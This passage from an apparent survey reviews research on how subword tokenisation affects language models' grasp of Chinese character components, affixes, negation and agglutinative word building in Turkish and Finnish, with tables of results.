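Haslett acknowledges that he could not separate radicals from shared bytes here, because too few characters share a radical but not a first byte. He does not consider this a flaw, since the shared bytes are the information that a longer token removes. That is a fair defence of the claim that byte tokens give useful clues, but a model that relies on those clues will be wrong whenever the bytes match and the radicals don't, as in the first three experiments.

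### The same test on European suffixes

Because Chinese is an unusual case, Haslett tested suffixes in 12 European languages in Experiment 6, again asking which of five words was unlike the others. Four words ended in the same suffix, which was their last token. The fifth had the same suffix and the same last token, the same suffix in a different token, or a different suffix. All five words had the same part of speech, length in bytes and number of tokens, and similar frequency.

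One French group contained *portons*, *sortons*, *perdons*, *nichons* and *entrons*. All five end in *-ons*, but GPT-4's last token is *ons* in the first four and *rons* in *entrons*, as in the worked example of byte-pair encoding. In an English group of *fermenting*, *professing*, *captioning*, *enveloping* and *whimpering*, the last token of *whimpering* is *pering*.

| The fifth word has | GPT-4 and GPT-4o pick it | Llama 3 picks it |
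|---|---|---|
| Same suffix, same last token | about 20% | about 20% |
| Same suffix, different last token | 34% | 26% |
| Different suffix | over 90% | about 60% |

Chance is 20 per cent, so a different last token raised the choice of the fifth word by about 14 points in GPT-4 and GPT-4o and about six in Llama 3. These averages come from more than 27,000 questions per model, and the differences are highly significant. In separate tests for each language, the difference was significant in all but Hungarian for GPT-4, all but Finnish and Swedish for GPT-4o, and seven of the 12 languages for Llama 3. It was significant in English for every model, so a large amount of training text does not remove the effect.

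The size of the effect needs careful interpretation because a word such as *entrons* has the same suffix as the other four, so the question has no correct answer and a slight difference can decide a forced choice. The models still relied far more on the real suffix than on the token, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o almost always identified a word with a different suffix. The experiment shows that tokens influence how models group words, but not that this influence causes many errors in ordinary use.

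The influence may not always be harmful. *Large Language Model Tokens are Psychologically Salient*, by Haslett, Chan and Hsiao, compared model judgements with data from human readers in 17 languages. GPT-4o and Llama 3 overrated the similarity of words that share a token, such as French *aspirine* and *morphine*, which share *ine*. But people also recognised a word faster after reading one that ended in the same token, and other shared letters explained much less of this speed-up. Tokens seem to correspond to some of the word parts that readers use.

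### What models know about the parts of characters

Models can learn about radicals without relying on bytes, because dictionaries, textbooks and web pages describe them in words. Wu and colleagues built a benchmark of 14,648 characters to test what models know about radicals. They use "radical" for any large component of a character, not just the one that hints at its meaning, and they asked models to list each character's components in order.

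Claude 3, a model from 2024, named the first component correctly for 70.0 per cent of characters, the second for 5.6 per cent and the third for 0.4 per cent. GPT-4's figures were 57.9, 6.3 and 0.2 per cent. In many characters the first component is the semantic radical. Flower (花), for example, has the grass radical on top and 化 (*huà*) below, which hints at its pronunciation, *huā*. Wu and colleagues suggest that models connect the radical with the character's meaning. A model that knows 花 means flower can guess the grass radical without knowing how the character looks, but the meaning will not help it find 化. Pictures of the characters did not help either model, and their accuracy on the first component fell to about 10 per cent.

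In a side experiment, the researchers tested how much information Unicode numbers contain. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to identify a character's layout, such as left-right or top-bottom, from a code that replaced the character. Accuracy was 39.8 per cent with Unicode numbers and 43.8 per cent with lists of strokes, but only 13.9 per cent with pinyin, the standard spelling of Mandarin in Latin letters. Unicode's order therefore gives a model almost as much information about layout as a list of strokes does.

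They also tested whether prompting models to use components helps with ordinary tasks. Models had to label the part of speech of a word in a short stretch of text. One prompt asked them to reason step by step. Another also told them to split unfamiliar words into components and use any helpful ones. A third supplied the correct components. The table gives F1 scores on one of the three datasets.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Model finds components | Correct components supplied |
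|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 76.20 | 76.72 | 77.35 |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.61 | 69.90 | 73.46 |
| ERNIE-Lite | 30.35 | 30.29 | 41.29 |

All seven models did better on all three datasets when the prompt supplied the correct components than with the ordinary prompt. The gains were largest for weak models and only about one point for GPT-4. Some of the improvement may come from the extra steps in the prompt rather than the components. GPT-3.5 gained seven points with components that it found itself, although it is poor at finding them. The last two columns give a fairer comparison, because the main difference between them is whether the components are correct. Correct components added 0.6 points for GPT-4 and 11 for ERNIE-Lite, a small model from the Chinese company Baidu. A few models, including OpenAI's o1-mini, did slightly worse on some datasets with the correct components than with their own.

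Results were mixed when the models had to find names or divide a sentence into words. Alibaba's Qwen 72B scored 3.1 points lower at finding names in newspaper text and 4.1 points higher on social media posts. Wu and colleagues traced many errors to cases where the model classified the sentence as having no unfamiliar words and so never used the components. They suspect that the longer prompt then hurt performance.

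Components are also an unreliable guide to meaning. Wu and colleagues checked 100 characters by hand and found 12 in which no component gave any useful hint. The character 况 originally meant cold water and has the ice radical, but today it appears mainly in words for "situation".

*CNeo-Bench* (2026) tests 18 newer models on recent Chinese slang, some of which writes a character as its separate parts. Most open models scored below 20 per cent on this kind of slang, while the Chinese model Kimi-K2.5 scored 82.6 per cent. None of these models receives the parts of a character encoded as a single token, so the difference probably comes from their training. Ancient characters are harder. In *AncientBench* (2025), people generally scored more than 30 per cent higher than models on questions about the characters' form.

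### Tokens made from components

If whole characters hide their components, a tokeniser could work on the components instead. Si, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Sub-Character Tokenization for Chinese Pretrained Language Models*, replaced each character with a short code for its shape or pronunciation, then built subword tokens from the codes. The texts then took fewer tokens, and models trained on them performed about as well as ordinary ones. The pronunciation codes give characters that sound alike the same tokens, so the model could cope with typing errors where the writer picks a different character with the same sound.

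These models were used only to understand text, not to generate it. A model that writes one component at a time can produce a sequence that matches no existing character. Wu and Yan (2026), in *CNM-BERT*, note that Si and colleagues considered their own method unsuitable for free text generation. Wu and Yan therefore kept one token per character and added a second vector, which a small network calculates from the character's components and their arrangement.

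CNM-BERT was tested on the characters Wu and colleagues had collected. The hardest cases were characters missing from the vocabulary, which an ordinary BERT-type model receives only as a token meaning "unknown". In identifying components, such models scored at most 7.4 out of 100 (F1), compared with about 45 for a shape-based model of the kind Si and colleagues built and 56.1 for CNM-BERT. This is a large gain, but CNM-BERT receives the components as input, so the test mostly shows that it can recover what it was given. On a set of ordinary Chinese language tasks, it beat the best earlier model by an average of only 0.18 points at one model size and 0.19 at another.

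Jang and colleagues asked whether components help a model to predict text. They trained models with about 120 million parameters on the same six billion or so characters of Chinese text, varying only the encoding. One version gave each character its own symbol. Others split each character into UTF-8 bytes or into components. For example, splitting into components turned 悬 ("to hang") into a symbol for a top-bottom arrangement followed by 县 and 心. One round of this splitting reduced the number of symbols from 20,902 to about 3,000, and two rounds to 1,138.

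Models did better when their encoding made the text shorter (*r* = 0.911). The component versions did about as well as their length would predict, so the information in the components brought no further gain. In Korean, a version that always split a syllable into three letter units did better than one with whole syllables, but a version that used two units where possible did not. Jang and colleagues suggest that components help only when every character has the same number of them, which is not true of Chinese. The models were small, and the study measured only how well they predicted characters, so it does not show how much they knew about radicals.

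Another approach is to give the model text as an image, in which the components of the characters are visible. Xiang and Guan (2026) did this in *One Image, No Tokens* and found an advantage over ordinary token input in Chinese, but the advantage did not carry over directly to English.

### A 2026 model converted to bytes

Haslett suggested models that read single bytes as a possible remedy. In *One Byte, One Token*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested this on a recent model, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. In the model's normal form, 99.4 per cent of the characters in Chinese text are not split into bytes, so misleading first tokens are rare but radicals are usually hidden. The researchers reduced the vocabulary from about 248,000 entries to 384, leaving the 256 byte values and some special symbols. They then trained the model further on text written by the original model and on Wikipedia.

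The table gives the percentage of correct answers on some of the tests of Chinese characters, each with 200 questions. The models answered without writing out their reasoning first.

| Task | Original tokens | Single bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Name the radical | 71.5 | 76.5 |
| Count the strokes | 63.0 | 47.0 |
| Find the character that sounds the same | 96.5 | 57.5 |
| Delete a given character from a sentence | 62.0 | 94.5 |

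The byte model was much better than the original at editing text character by character, but only five points better at naming radicals, a difference that could be chance with 200 questions. On 100 questions where both models could reason before answering, the original scored 72 per cent and the byte model 64 per cent, which could also be chance.

The byte model gained less than Haslett's three-token scores would suggest, but the tasks differ. A model can guess that two characters share a radical because their bytes match, but to name the radical, it must also have learned which bytes go with it. The conversion also damaged the model's other knowledge of characters, and Zhang and colleagues think that the model had not fully relearned the three-byte spellings. A byte model trained from the start might do better.

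The original's 71.5 per cent shows that a model can learn most radicals from text about characters, even though its tokens hide them. The byte version generated Chinese at about a quarter of the original's speed, because it needs three steps per character, while the original needs fewer than one on average.

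## Understanding words that are cut in the wrong place

Haslett's experiments show that tokens influence which words a model groups together, but they don't establish whether a bad cut makes a model misunderstand a word. Researchers test this by comparing how models handle well-cut and badly cut words. Badly cut words are often rare, so a fair test compares either the same word cut in two ways or different words that are equally common.

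### The same words cut in two ways

Hofmann and colleagues ran the first kind of test in 2021, with BERT. One version received each word as BERT's tokeniser cuts it, and another, DelBERT, received the stem and the affixes. Both versions had the same vocabulary and differed only in the tokens chosen for each word. For *superbizarre*, BERT's tokeniser produces the misleading first token *superb*, while DelBERT received *super*, a hyphen and *bizarre*. The hyphen let the stem keep the token it has at the start of a word.

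The researchers collected words with derivational affixes from Amazon reviews, scientific articles and the discussion site Reddit, between 85,000 and 240,000 from each. Depending on the source, the models had to judge from the word alone whether it came mainly from negative or positive reviews, physics or computer science articles, or entertainment or discussion forums. Training used 60 per cent of the words and the final test a different 20 per cent. The table gives average F1 scores over 20 training runs.

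| Source of the words | BERT's own tokens | Stem and affixes |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 62.4 | 63.9 |
| Scientific articles | 70.0 | 72.3 |
| Reddit | 66.4 | 70.1 |

There was limited room for larger gains, since people who judged 100 words from each source were right only 71 to 78 per cent of the time. Hofmann and colleagues also trained a version that received the correct stem but no information about the affixes. On Reddit words it scored 68.4, better than BERT, which received the whole word in its usual tokens.

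The better cut raised accuracy by an average of 2.3 points for prefixes and 1.3 points for suffixes. The researchers attribute the larger gain for prefixes partly to BERT's tokeniser, which broke up the stem in about 90 per cent of the words with a given prefix, on average, but in only about 50 per cent of those with a given suffix. Their other reason is that prefixes always affect a word's meaning. *Un-*, for example, makes *amusing* negative and *biased* positive. In the Amazon test, the prefixes that gained most were ones that can reverse a judgement, such as *non-*, *anti-* and *pseudo-*.

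Some of the worst errors came from tokens that happen to be other words. The next table shows the average probability that each version gave to the correct answer. Hofmann and colleagues picked these words for their extreme differences, so they are not typical.

| Word | BERT's own tokens | Probability with these | Probability with stem and affixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *overseasoned* (negative) | *overseas*, *oned* | 0.219 | 0.956 |
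| *promosque* (discussion) | *promo*, *sque* | 0.066 | 0.961 |
| *applausive* (positive) | *app*, *laus*, *ive* | 0.029 | 0.847 |

Frequency cannot explain the gain, because the two versions received the same words, but it does determine where the gain occurs. DelBERT did better on words that occurred up to 500 times in the collection. On more common words the two versions did about equally well, except on Amazon, where BERT with its usual tokens was slightly better. The two-route account predicts this pattern, because DelBERT's unfamiliar tokens gave it no access to the meanings that BERT had stored under the usual ones.

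However, DelBERT's input differed in more than where the words were cut. The hyphen marks the end of the prefix, and the researchers also restored letters that English spelling drops, so DelBERT received *isotopize* as *isotope* and *ize*. The test words also all had stems and affixes in BERT's vocabulary, so a good cut was always available. Many rare words in ordinary text have stems that are not in the vocabulary, and the gain would probably be smaller for these.

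### Different words sorted by their tokens

Batsuren and colleagues sorted words by how existing tokenisers cut them. Their program, umLabeller, labels a cut "morphological" if the tokens match morphemes or groups of morphemes in a database, with one mismatch allowed, and "alien" otherwise. Words that are a single token form a separate group. In a manual check of 300 words, the program was right 98 per cent of the time. A word's label depends on the tokeniser. *Clerking* is alien in a GPT tokeniser (*cler*, *king*) but morphological in that of Google's ALBERT (*clerk*, *ing*), while *stepstones* is morphological in the GPT tokeniser (*step*, *stones*) but alien in ALBERT's (*steps*, *tones*).

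The researchers then tested four BERT-style models on words left out of the training data for each task. One task was to decide whether a definition fitted a word. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Word has its own token | Morphological cut | Alien cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 93.3 | 71.4 | 67.2 |
| BERT | 95.3 | 77.0 | 72.4 |
| RoBERTa | 95.6 | 72.4 | 66.8 |
| DeBERTa | 95.9 | 75.5 | 68.4 |

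Every model did four to seven points worse on alien cuts, which don't follow morpheme boundaries. In a second task, deciding whether a word contains an inflection, a derivation or a compound, the gap was 2.7 to 7.2 points.

These groups contain different words, and Batsuren and colleagues report no adjustment for frequency. Words with their own token (the first column), which are mostly common, scored about 21 points higher than words with a morphological cut, which suggests how much frequency could matter. The other two groups may also differ in frequency, because a tokeniser can cut at the edge of a stem only if the stem was frequent enough to become a token. Words with alien cuts probably have rarer stems, and this alone could produce a gap of a few points.

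In a third task, the models had to decide whether two words were related in meaning. Averaged over the four models, they were right on 89.6 per cent of pairs in which both words had a morphological cut, 77.7 per cent of pairs in which both had an alien cut, and only 75.4 per cent of pairs in which each word was a single token. A bad cut cannot explain the low score for words that were not cut, so the groups must differ in other ways too.

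Pawar, Apte and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Words, Broken Performance*, looked for the effect in longer texts. They gave seven tasks, including mathematical problems, programming and questions about a passage, to the open models Phi, Mistral, Qwen and Llama. In 12 of the 28 combinations of model and task, the inputs that led to wrong answers contained more split words, at the 5 per cent significance level. For Llama on two of the tasks, they contained fewer.

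A more elaborate measure, based on how improbable the tokens of each split word were under the model, gave a significant result in 17 combinations. This measure may partly reflect rarity, because unusual words are improbable however a tokeniser cuts them, and Pawar and colleagues did not control for word frequency. They claim only a correlation, and they call bad tokenisation a weak cause of errors.

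Researchers can separate the effect of frequency from the effect of splitting without training a model twice. In *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025) used the fact that BPE adds strings to its vocabulary in order and stops at a size the developer chose in advance. The last strings added are very similar in frequency to the first ones left out. If a model does much better on the last strings added than on the first ones left out, the likely reason is that the added strings have their own tokens.

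Lesci and colleagues trained English models and compared strings on either side of the vocabulary limit. In a model with 57 million parameters, having a token of its own made a string about 17 times as probable as it would have been in two tokens. With 850 million parameters the factor was about 2.7, and it did not seem to shrink with further training. This is good evidence that splitting a string makes models give it a lower probability, even when frequency is equal. However, the researchers measured how well the models predict strings, not how well they understand them, and did not compare good cuts with bad ones.

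### Consistent cuts and correct cuts

Outside researchers cannot retrain a model like GPT-4o with a different tokeniser, so Di Marco and Fraser (2024), in *Subword Segmentation in LLMs*, also compared groups of words, but they only compared words of similar frequency. They gave GPT-4o inflected verbs in ten European languages and asked for the dictionary form. In one group, the tokeniser had cut between stem and ending, as in French *commandait* ("was ordering"), which becomes *command* and *ait*. In the other, a token ran across that boundary, as in *commandaient*, which becomes *comm*, *anda* and *ient*.

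The verbs fell into three frequency bands, based on how often the verb form occurs in Wikipedia, with up to 500 verbs per group in each band. Only Italian showed a significant advantage for cuts at the boundary, and the advantage appeared in all three bands. Among the rarest Italian forms, GPT-4o got 490 of 500 right with a cut at the boundary and 455 without. Among the rarest English forms, it did slightly worse with a cut at the boundary, getting 469 right compared with 485 without. But accuracy was above 90 per cent in most groups, so the task may have been too easy to reveal a small effect.

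Di Marco and Fraser then asked whether it matters that a tokeniser cuts all forms of a verb in the same way. They measured this with the overlap coefficient. If *A* and *B* are the sets of tokens in two forms of a verb, then

overlap(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / min(|*A*|, |*B*|)

GPT-4o's tokeniser cuts Italian *sorprendere* ("to surprise") into *s*, *or*, *pr* and *endere*. The form *sorprenderebbe* has the same four tokens followed by *bbe*, so the overlap is 1. *Sorprese* is cut into *s*, *or*, *pre* and *se*, and shares only two of those four tokens, so the overlap is 0.5. None of these cuts isolates the stem, so a tokeniser can split related forms consistently without splitting them at morpheme boundaries.

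For each of nine languages, the study used 200 verb forms from the verbs with the highest average overlap and 200 from those with the lowest. English was left out because it has few verb forms. GPT-4o had to find the dictionary form or, in a second task, produce an inflected form from a grammatical description. The table gives the average percentage correct across the nine languages, calculated from the published counts for prompts without a solved example.

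| Task | Occurrences of the form in Wikipedia | Consistent cuts | Inconsistent cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the dictionary form | more than 500 | 97.3 | 89.8 |
| Find the dictionary form | 10 or fewer | 96.9 | 84.4 |
| Produce the inflected form | more than 500 | 96.9 | 92.2 |
| Produce the inflected form | 10 or fewer | 92.6 | 77.1 |

The gap between consistent and inconsistent cuts is larger for rare forms, as in Hofmann's results, and it varies a great deal between languages. For rare Hungarian forms, GPT-4o found the dictionary form of 158 verbs out of 200 with consistent cuts and 72 with inconsistent ones. For rare Portuguese forms, the figures were 200 and 197.

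The start of the word seems to matter most. Among rare Swedish forms, GPT-4o got 99 of 100 right when the tokens resembled those of the dictionary form, 99 when only the first token matched, and 85 when even the first token differed. Di Marco and Fraser suggest that the first token may already contain most of the relevant meaning. A simpler possible explanation is that the correct answer is a string, and the model can begin by copying its first token when that token is already in the prompt. Copying also made new words with a prefix easy to write when a space separated the prefix from the base.

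A more serious problem with the comparison is that some of the gap may come from irregular verbs. Some verbs change their stem, as in Italian *vincere* ("to win") and *vinto* ("won"), and no tokeniser that only cuts strings can give such forms the same tokens. These verbs are also harder regardless of tokenisation, because the model has to know the change. The researchers left out the ten most common irregular verbs in each language, but they acknowledge that they mostly ignored stem changes.

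The control for frequency is also rough, because Di Marco and Fraser counted only the form in the prompt. A form that occurs five times in Wikipedia may belong to a common verb or to a very rare one, and the model will have learned the common verb much better. *MORFES* (2026), a test of modern Greek inflection, therefore sums the frequencies of several basic forms of each verb.

A controlled experiment gives some support to the idea that consistency matters more than correctness. In *Does Morphological Correctness Matter for Tokenization?*, consistent but linguistically wrong cuts helped small Tagalog translation models about as much as correct ones.

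### Negative prefixes and suffixes

If hiding a prefix does serious harm, the harm should appear in words such as *unintended*, where the prefix reverses the meaning. Truong, Otmakhova and colleagues tested this in *Revisiting subword tokenization* (2024) with a list of 2,089 English words with a negative affix and 2,055 opposites without one. They first checked whether the affix was a separate token. BERT's tokeniser cuts *anticlinal* into *anti*, *clin* and *al*, which counts as correct, while GPT-4's cuts it into *antic*, *l* and *inal*. The best tokeniser kept about 75 per cent of the affixes separate, GPT-4's 67 per cent and BERT's 52 per cent.

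The models nevertheless recognised most of the negations. The small models were trained on part of the list, and the quality of their tokens made little difference. BERT classified 94.9 per cent of the words correctly and ALBERT 94.5 per cent, although ALBERT's tokeniser kept 74 per cent of the affixes separate. Larger models received two solved examples and no training. Keeping the affix separate did not correlate significantly with a correct answer.

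They then put a hyphen after the prefix or before the suffix, as in *un-intended*, which made the tokenisers separate almost all the affixes. The table gives percentages for the negated words.

| Model | Affix separate, normal spelling | Correct answers | Affix separate, with hyphen | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 67.0 | 89.0 | 92.9 | 91.6 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 65.8 | 76.7 | 98.4 | 95.6 |
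| Flan-T5, 11 billion parameters | 75.0 | 85.5 | 96.8 | 94.8 |

The words are the same, so their frequency cannot explain the improvement. But Truong and colleagues report hyphenated results only for the negated words. A model that treated any hyphen as a sign of negation would also have improved, so the cut may explain only part of the gain. This gain was smallest for GPT-4, the most capable of the three models.

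Many errors were unrelated to tokenisation. Of GPT-4's 235 mistakes with normal spelling, about 42 per cent involved words that reverse an action or a direction, such as *detach* and *downstairs*. Whether these count as negations depends partly on the definition. Rare words such as *asyndetic* made up only 4.7 per cent of the mistakes, so word frequency is unlikely to have hidden a large effect of the cuts in GPT-4's results.

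Tests with invented words gave similar results. The researchers attached 40 negative and 40 other affixes to 11 invented words to make items such as *dis-roagly* and *auto-roagly*. The models identified between 96 and 100 per cent of the items without a negative affix, but only 43 to 63 per cent of those with one, even though the tokenisers had kept the negative affixes separate. Most errors involved affixes such as *re-* and *para-*, whose meaning depends on the word, and the models had no known word to rely on.

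The opposite mistake, treating a word as negative when it is not, was also rare. Truong and colleagues collected 330 words in which Flan-T5's tokeniser happens to produce a string that looks like a negative affix, and the model classified 95.8 per cent of them correctly. Most of its errors were on words such as *unidirectional*, where the tokeniser had separated *un*.

Truong and colleagues tested whether negative affixes cause trouble in a practical task by asking the three larger models to judge whether film review sentences were positive or negative. On one dataset, the models did about as well on sentences containing a negative affix as on other sentences, and on a second dataset they did better on the sentences with negative affixes. Replacing *uninteresting* with *not interesting* lowered accuracy slightly. They conclude that bad cuts have a minimal effect on such tasks.

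The sentence test supports this only indirectly. It compared sentences with and without negative affixes, and did not separate well-cut words from badly cut ones. The researchers also point out that a review usually contains other clues to the writer's opinion, so a model could miss the *un-* and still give the right answer. The word tests are better evidence. They show that models can learn what a common negated word means even when it is badly cut, which agrees with Hofmann's finding that BERT gained nothing from better cuts in frequent words.

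### Invented Italian words

A model cannot recall a word that has never occurred before. *Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026) uses such words to compare five models with Italian speakers. The data came from an earlier study in which 60 people saw a real word, such as *alcolismo* ("alcoholism"), and two invented ones, such as *enfi* and *mavinchi*, and chose the invented word that seemed closer in meaning to the real one. There were 50 such questions.

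The researchers also compared the human choices with those of fastText, the older method Haslett used to measure similarity in meaning. FastText calculates a word's vector from all the overlapping groups of letters in it. For *mesetta*, the three-letter groups include *mes*, *ese*, *set*, *ett* and *tta*, so any familiar group can contribute to the vector wherever it begins. A language model receives the word divided in only one way. GPT-4o's tokeniser happens to divide *mesetta* into *mes* and *etta*, a real Italian diminutive suffix, but it divides *silargloipe* into *sil*, *arg*, *lo* and *ipe*.

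FastText matched a participant's choice 66.3 per cent of the time. The language models did so 48.5 to 58.8 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. The language models were GPT-4o, o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Minerva-7B, which its developers trained with Italian as a main language. Only Minerva was significantly above chance, and only with one of two prompts. Telling the models to answer as a young native speaker of Italian made no consistent difference.

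Participants often disagreed with one another. The average disagreement corresponds to a split of about 71 to 29, so even a model that always gave the most popular answer would have agreed with individual participants only about 70 per cent of the time. FastText came close to that limit, but it may have had an advantage because the earlier researchers had used its similarity scores to choose the questions. The models' answers were also unstable. Depending on the model and the prompt, they gave the same answer in all three runs on 16 to 60 per cent of the questions, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing.

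In a second experiment, participants saw one invented word and chose between two real words. The language models made the same choice 44.3 to 59.7 per cent of the time, and four of the five were significantly above chance with at least one prompt. FastText scored 58.1 per cent, about the same as the best models. The two real words in each question had similar frequencies, so the models could not succeed by choosing the more common one.

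Chen and colleagues suggest two possible causes of the low scores in the first experiment, but they tested neither. One is tokenisation, because a model that uses tokens as its units of meaning may miss any letter pattern that a token boundary cuts through. The other is that most of the models had seen too little Italian to learn such patterns. Minerva's result in the first experiment weakly supports the second explanation, but it was no longer significant when the researchers compared all five models on the same questions.

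Frequency is less of a problem here than in the other studies, since all the invented words are equally unknown. But the experiments did not compare well-cut invented words with badly cut ones, which a test of the tokenisation account would require. Invented words also tend to have more tokens than real ones, as *Subword models struggle with word learning, but surprisal hides it* (2025) found with a BPE tokeniser. The answer options in the two experiments therefore differed in familiarity and probably also in how finely the tokeniser split them. The second experiment is also some evidence against tokenisation as the whole explanation, because the models still had to interpret an invented word from its tokens, and most did so about as well as fastText.

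## Building new words in Turkish, Finnish and Arabic

In the Italian experiments, models had to say what an invented word might mean. Building a word is a stricter test, because one misplaced letter makes the answer wrong. Turkish and Finnish suit this test because they are agglutinative, and Arabic adds the difficulty of interleaved roots and patterns.

### Roots and shuffled affixes

Ismayilzada and colleagues gave models two tasks. In the building task, the model was given a root and a shuffled list of affixes, and had to build a word using each affix exactly once. Given *küçük* ("small") and the affixes *ümüz*, *lüğ* and *den*, the correct answer is *küçüklüğümüzden* ("from our childhood"). In the judging task, the model was given a finished word and had to decide whether it was grammatical. The ungrammatical words had the correct morphemes in the wrong order, such as *evreneselliğ* instead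 of *evrenselliğe* ("to universality").

The Turkish list had 1,049 words, about 150 for each number of affixes from one to seven. The Finnish list had 480 words with one to six affixes. Every word also had a version with an invented root. In Turkish, the vowels of an affix depend on the last vowel of the root, so the plural is *-ler* in *evler* ("houses") but *-lar* in *arabalar* ("cars"). The researchers therefore kept the last vowel and consonant of each real root and changed the other letters. For example, *küçük* became *yivük* and took the same affixes.

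They tested GPT-4, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and, in Turkish only, two sizes of Cohere's Aya 23. For comparison, two native speakers of each language did the tasks on 70 Turkish or 60 Finnish words sampled from each list. The table gives the percentage of words built correctly when the prompt included five solved examples.

| | Turkish, real roots | Turkish, invented roots | Finnish, real roots | Finnish, invented roots |
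|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 97.1 | 95.0 | 85.0 | 83.3 |
| GPT-4 | 54.2 | 43.9 | 44.2 | 34.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 30.7 | 25.1 | 28.1 | 24.0 |
| Affixes joined in random order | 25.0 | 24.2 | 29.8 | 30.2 |

GPT-4 scored 43 points below the Turkish speakers on real roots and 51 points below them on invented ones. In Finnish the gaps were 40.8 and 48.9 points. In each language GPT-4 scored about ten points lower on invented roots than on real ones, while the speakers scored at most two points lower. The other models barely beat a random order or did worse. Random order scores as high as it does mainly because a word with one affix has only one possible order.

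GPT-4's accuracy in Turkish fell steeply as the number of affixes rose.

| Affixes | GPT-4, real roots | GPT-4, invented roots | Speakers, invented roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.0 | 96.7 | 100 |
| 2 | 85.3 | 72.0 | 95 |
| 3 | 66.0 | 55.5 | 95 |
| 4 | 43.7 | 37.3 | 100 |
| 5 | 40.0 | 23.9 | 95 |
| 6 | 28.0 | 11.6 | 100 |
| 7 | 20.6 | 10.1 | 80 |

With only one solved example in the prompt, GPT-4's accuracy on invented roots fell to 0.7 per cent for six affixes and 2.1 per cent for seven. Even these scores are above chance, because seven different affixes can be arranged in 5,040 orders. The model had learned something about the order of Turkish affixes, but not enough to order long chains reliably.

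Such long chains are rare in ordinary text. *Introducing TrGLUE and SentiTurca* (2025) describes a Turkish benchmark in which words have 2.25 morphemes on average and 95 per cent have five or fewer. A test with equal numbers of short and long words therefore makes GPT-4 look worse at Turkish than it would on typical text. But Turkish speakers also see few long words, and they could still build them.

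Ismayilzada and colleagues examined 178 of GPT-4's wrong answers for real roots and found that 69 per cent were valid Turkish words, but not the ones requested. Two-thirds contained an affix that was not on the list. For invented roots, 79 per cent of the wrong answers were ungrammatical. With these roots, the model had no familiar word to fall back on and had to rely on the rules.

Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step didn't help overall. In one case it took the root *hedef* ("target") and added *-in*, *-diğ* and *-le* in the order the prompt listed them. It produced the non-word *hedefindiğle* and gave it a meaning.

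The judging task requires no writing, so it can show whether the model's trouble lies only in spelling out long words. Ismayilzada and colleagues gave credit only if the model judged every version of a word correctly. GPT-4 did so for 76.6 per cent of the Turkish words with real roots and 51.4 per cent of those with invented roots, compared with 95.7 and 97.9 per cent for the speakers. The gaps were smaller in Finnish, at 8.8 and 25.2 points, partly because the speakers got only about 75 per cent of the words right. GPT-4 did especially badly on invented Turkish roots with a single affix, where most of its errors were rejections of correct words. It may have been reacting to the unfamiliar root instead of judging the affix.

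### Two controls

Ismayilzada and colleagues considered whether GPT-4's tokeniser was to blame. The prompt lists morphemes, but GPT-4 reads and writes tokens, and its tokeniser often splits Turkish words at points that don't fall between morphemes. In one control, they tokenised the finished word and listed those tokens in the prompt instead of the morphemes.

Averaged over the seven word lengths, GPT-4 was about as accurate with the tokeniser's pieces (about 52 per cent) as with the morphemes (54 per cent). The pieces lowered accuracy on short words, from 85.3 to 69.8 per cent for two affixes, and raised it slightly on long ones, from 20.6 to 25.7 per cent for seven. The researchers conclude that tokenisation may not be the underlying cause of the poor results.

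In the other control, they listed the morphemes in the correct order, so that the model only had to write them one after another.

| GPT-4 | Shuffled affixes | Correct order |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish, real roots | 54.2 | 73.0 |
| Turkish, invented roots | 43.9 | 66.7 |
| Finnish, real roots | 44.2 | 59.6 |
| Finnish, invented roots | 34.4 | 52.1 |

The gain was around 20 points for GPT-4 and smaller for most of the weaker models. Ordering affixes is therefore a large part of the difficulty. Better token boundaries alone would not remove this difficulty, because the ordinary prompt already marked where every morpheme began and ended.

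However, the controls do not rule out tokenisation as a cause. GPT-4 learned Turkish from text that its tokeniser had already split. If the tokens seldom separated one affix from the next, the model had few chances to learn which affix follows which, and listing morphemes in a prompt cannot make up for this. Testing this would require a model trained on text split differently. The control with the tokeniser's pieces also covered only GPT-4 and real Turkish roots.

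GPT-4 also failed on a third of the invented Turkish words when the affixes were already in order, which is surprising because the task then required only copying. Lerner and Yvon found that, with prefixes, models struggled to write a word in tokens other than those in the prompt, and this difficulty may explain some of the failures. A Turkish affix in a list follows a space, while the same affix inside a word does not, so GPT-4 probably had to change tokens here too. It also tended to add affixes that were not on the list, which could account for some of the failures. Ismayilzada and colleagues did not separate these causes.

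### Invented words in other languages

An earlier study, *Counting the Bugs in ChatGPT's Wugs* (Weissweiler, Hofmann and colleagues, 2023), found no sign that more tokens make an invented word harder to inflect. It tested GPT-3.5 on invented verbs in English and Tamil, invented nouns in German, and both in Turkish, and compared the model's answers with those of native speakers. With the best prompt, the model matched one of the speakers' five most common answers for 88.9 per cent of the German plurals, about as often as an average speaker did. In English the figure was 82.8 per cent, against 87.6 for the speakers. In Turkish, where only one answer is right, the model got 59 per cent of the simplest forms right and a third of the more complicated ones.

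Accuracy did not differ significantly between words with few tokens and words with many. This is weak evidence about morphemes, since the number of tokens doesn't show whether a word was split at its morpheme boundaries, and the Turkish test had only 40 items. Weissweiler and colleagues found a bias towards real words more striking. For example, the model gave *blushed* as the past tense of the invented verb *blus*, and *Ozeane* ("oceans") as the plural of *Ozeak*. The bias was strongest in English and German, the languages with the most training text.

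Subword tokenisation may have hurt language models' analysis of Finnish nouns. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2024), in *LLMs' morphological analyses of complex FST-generated Finnish words*, used a rule-based program to generate about 25 million noun forms and drew 2,000 at random. Most were so unusual that the models had probably never seen them. Given a form and its dictionary entry, the model had to name the number, case and possessive suffix. GPT-4 Turbo did best but scored below the 84 per cent that a small neural network reached after training on 80,000 such words.

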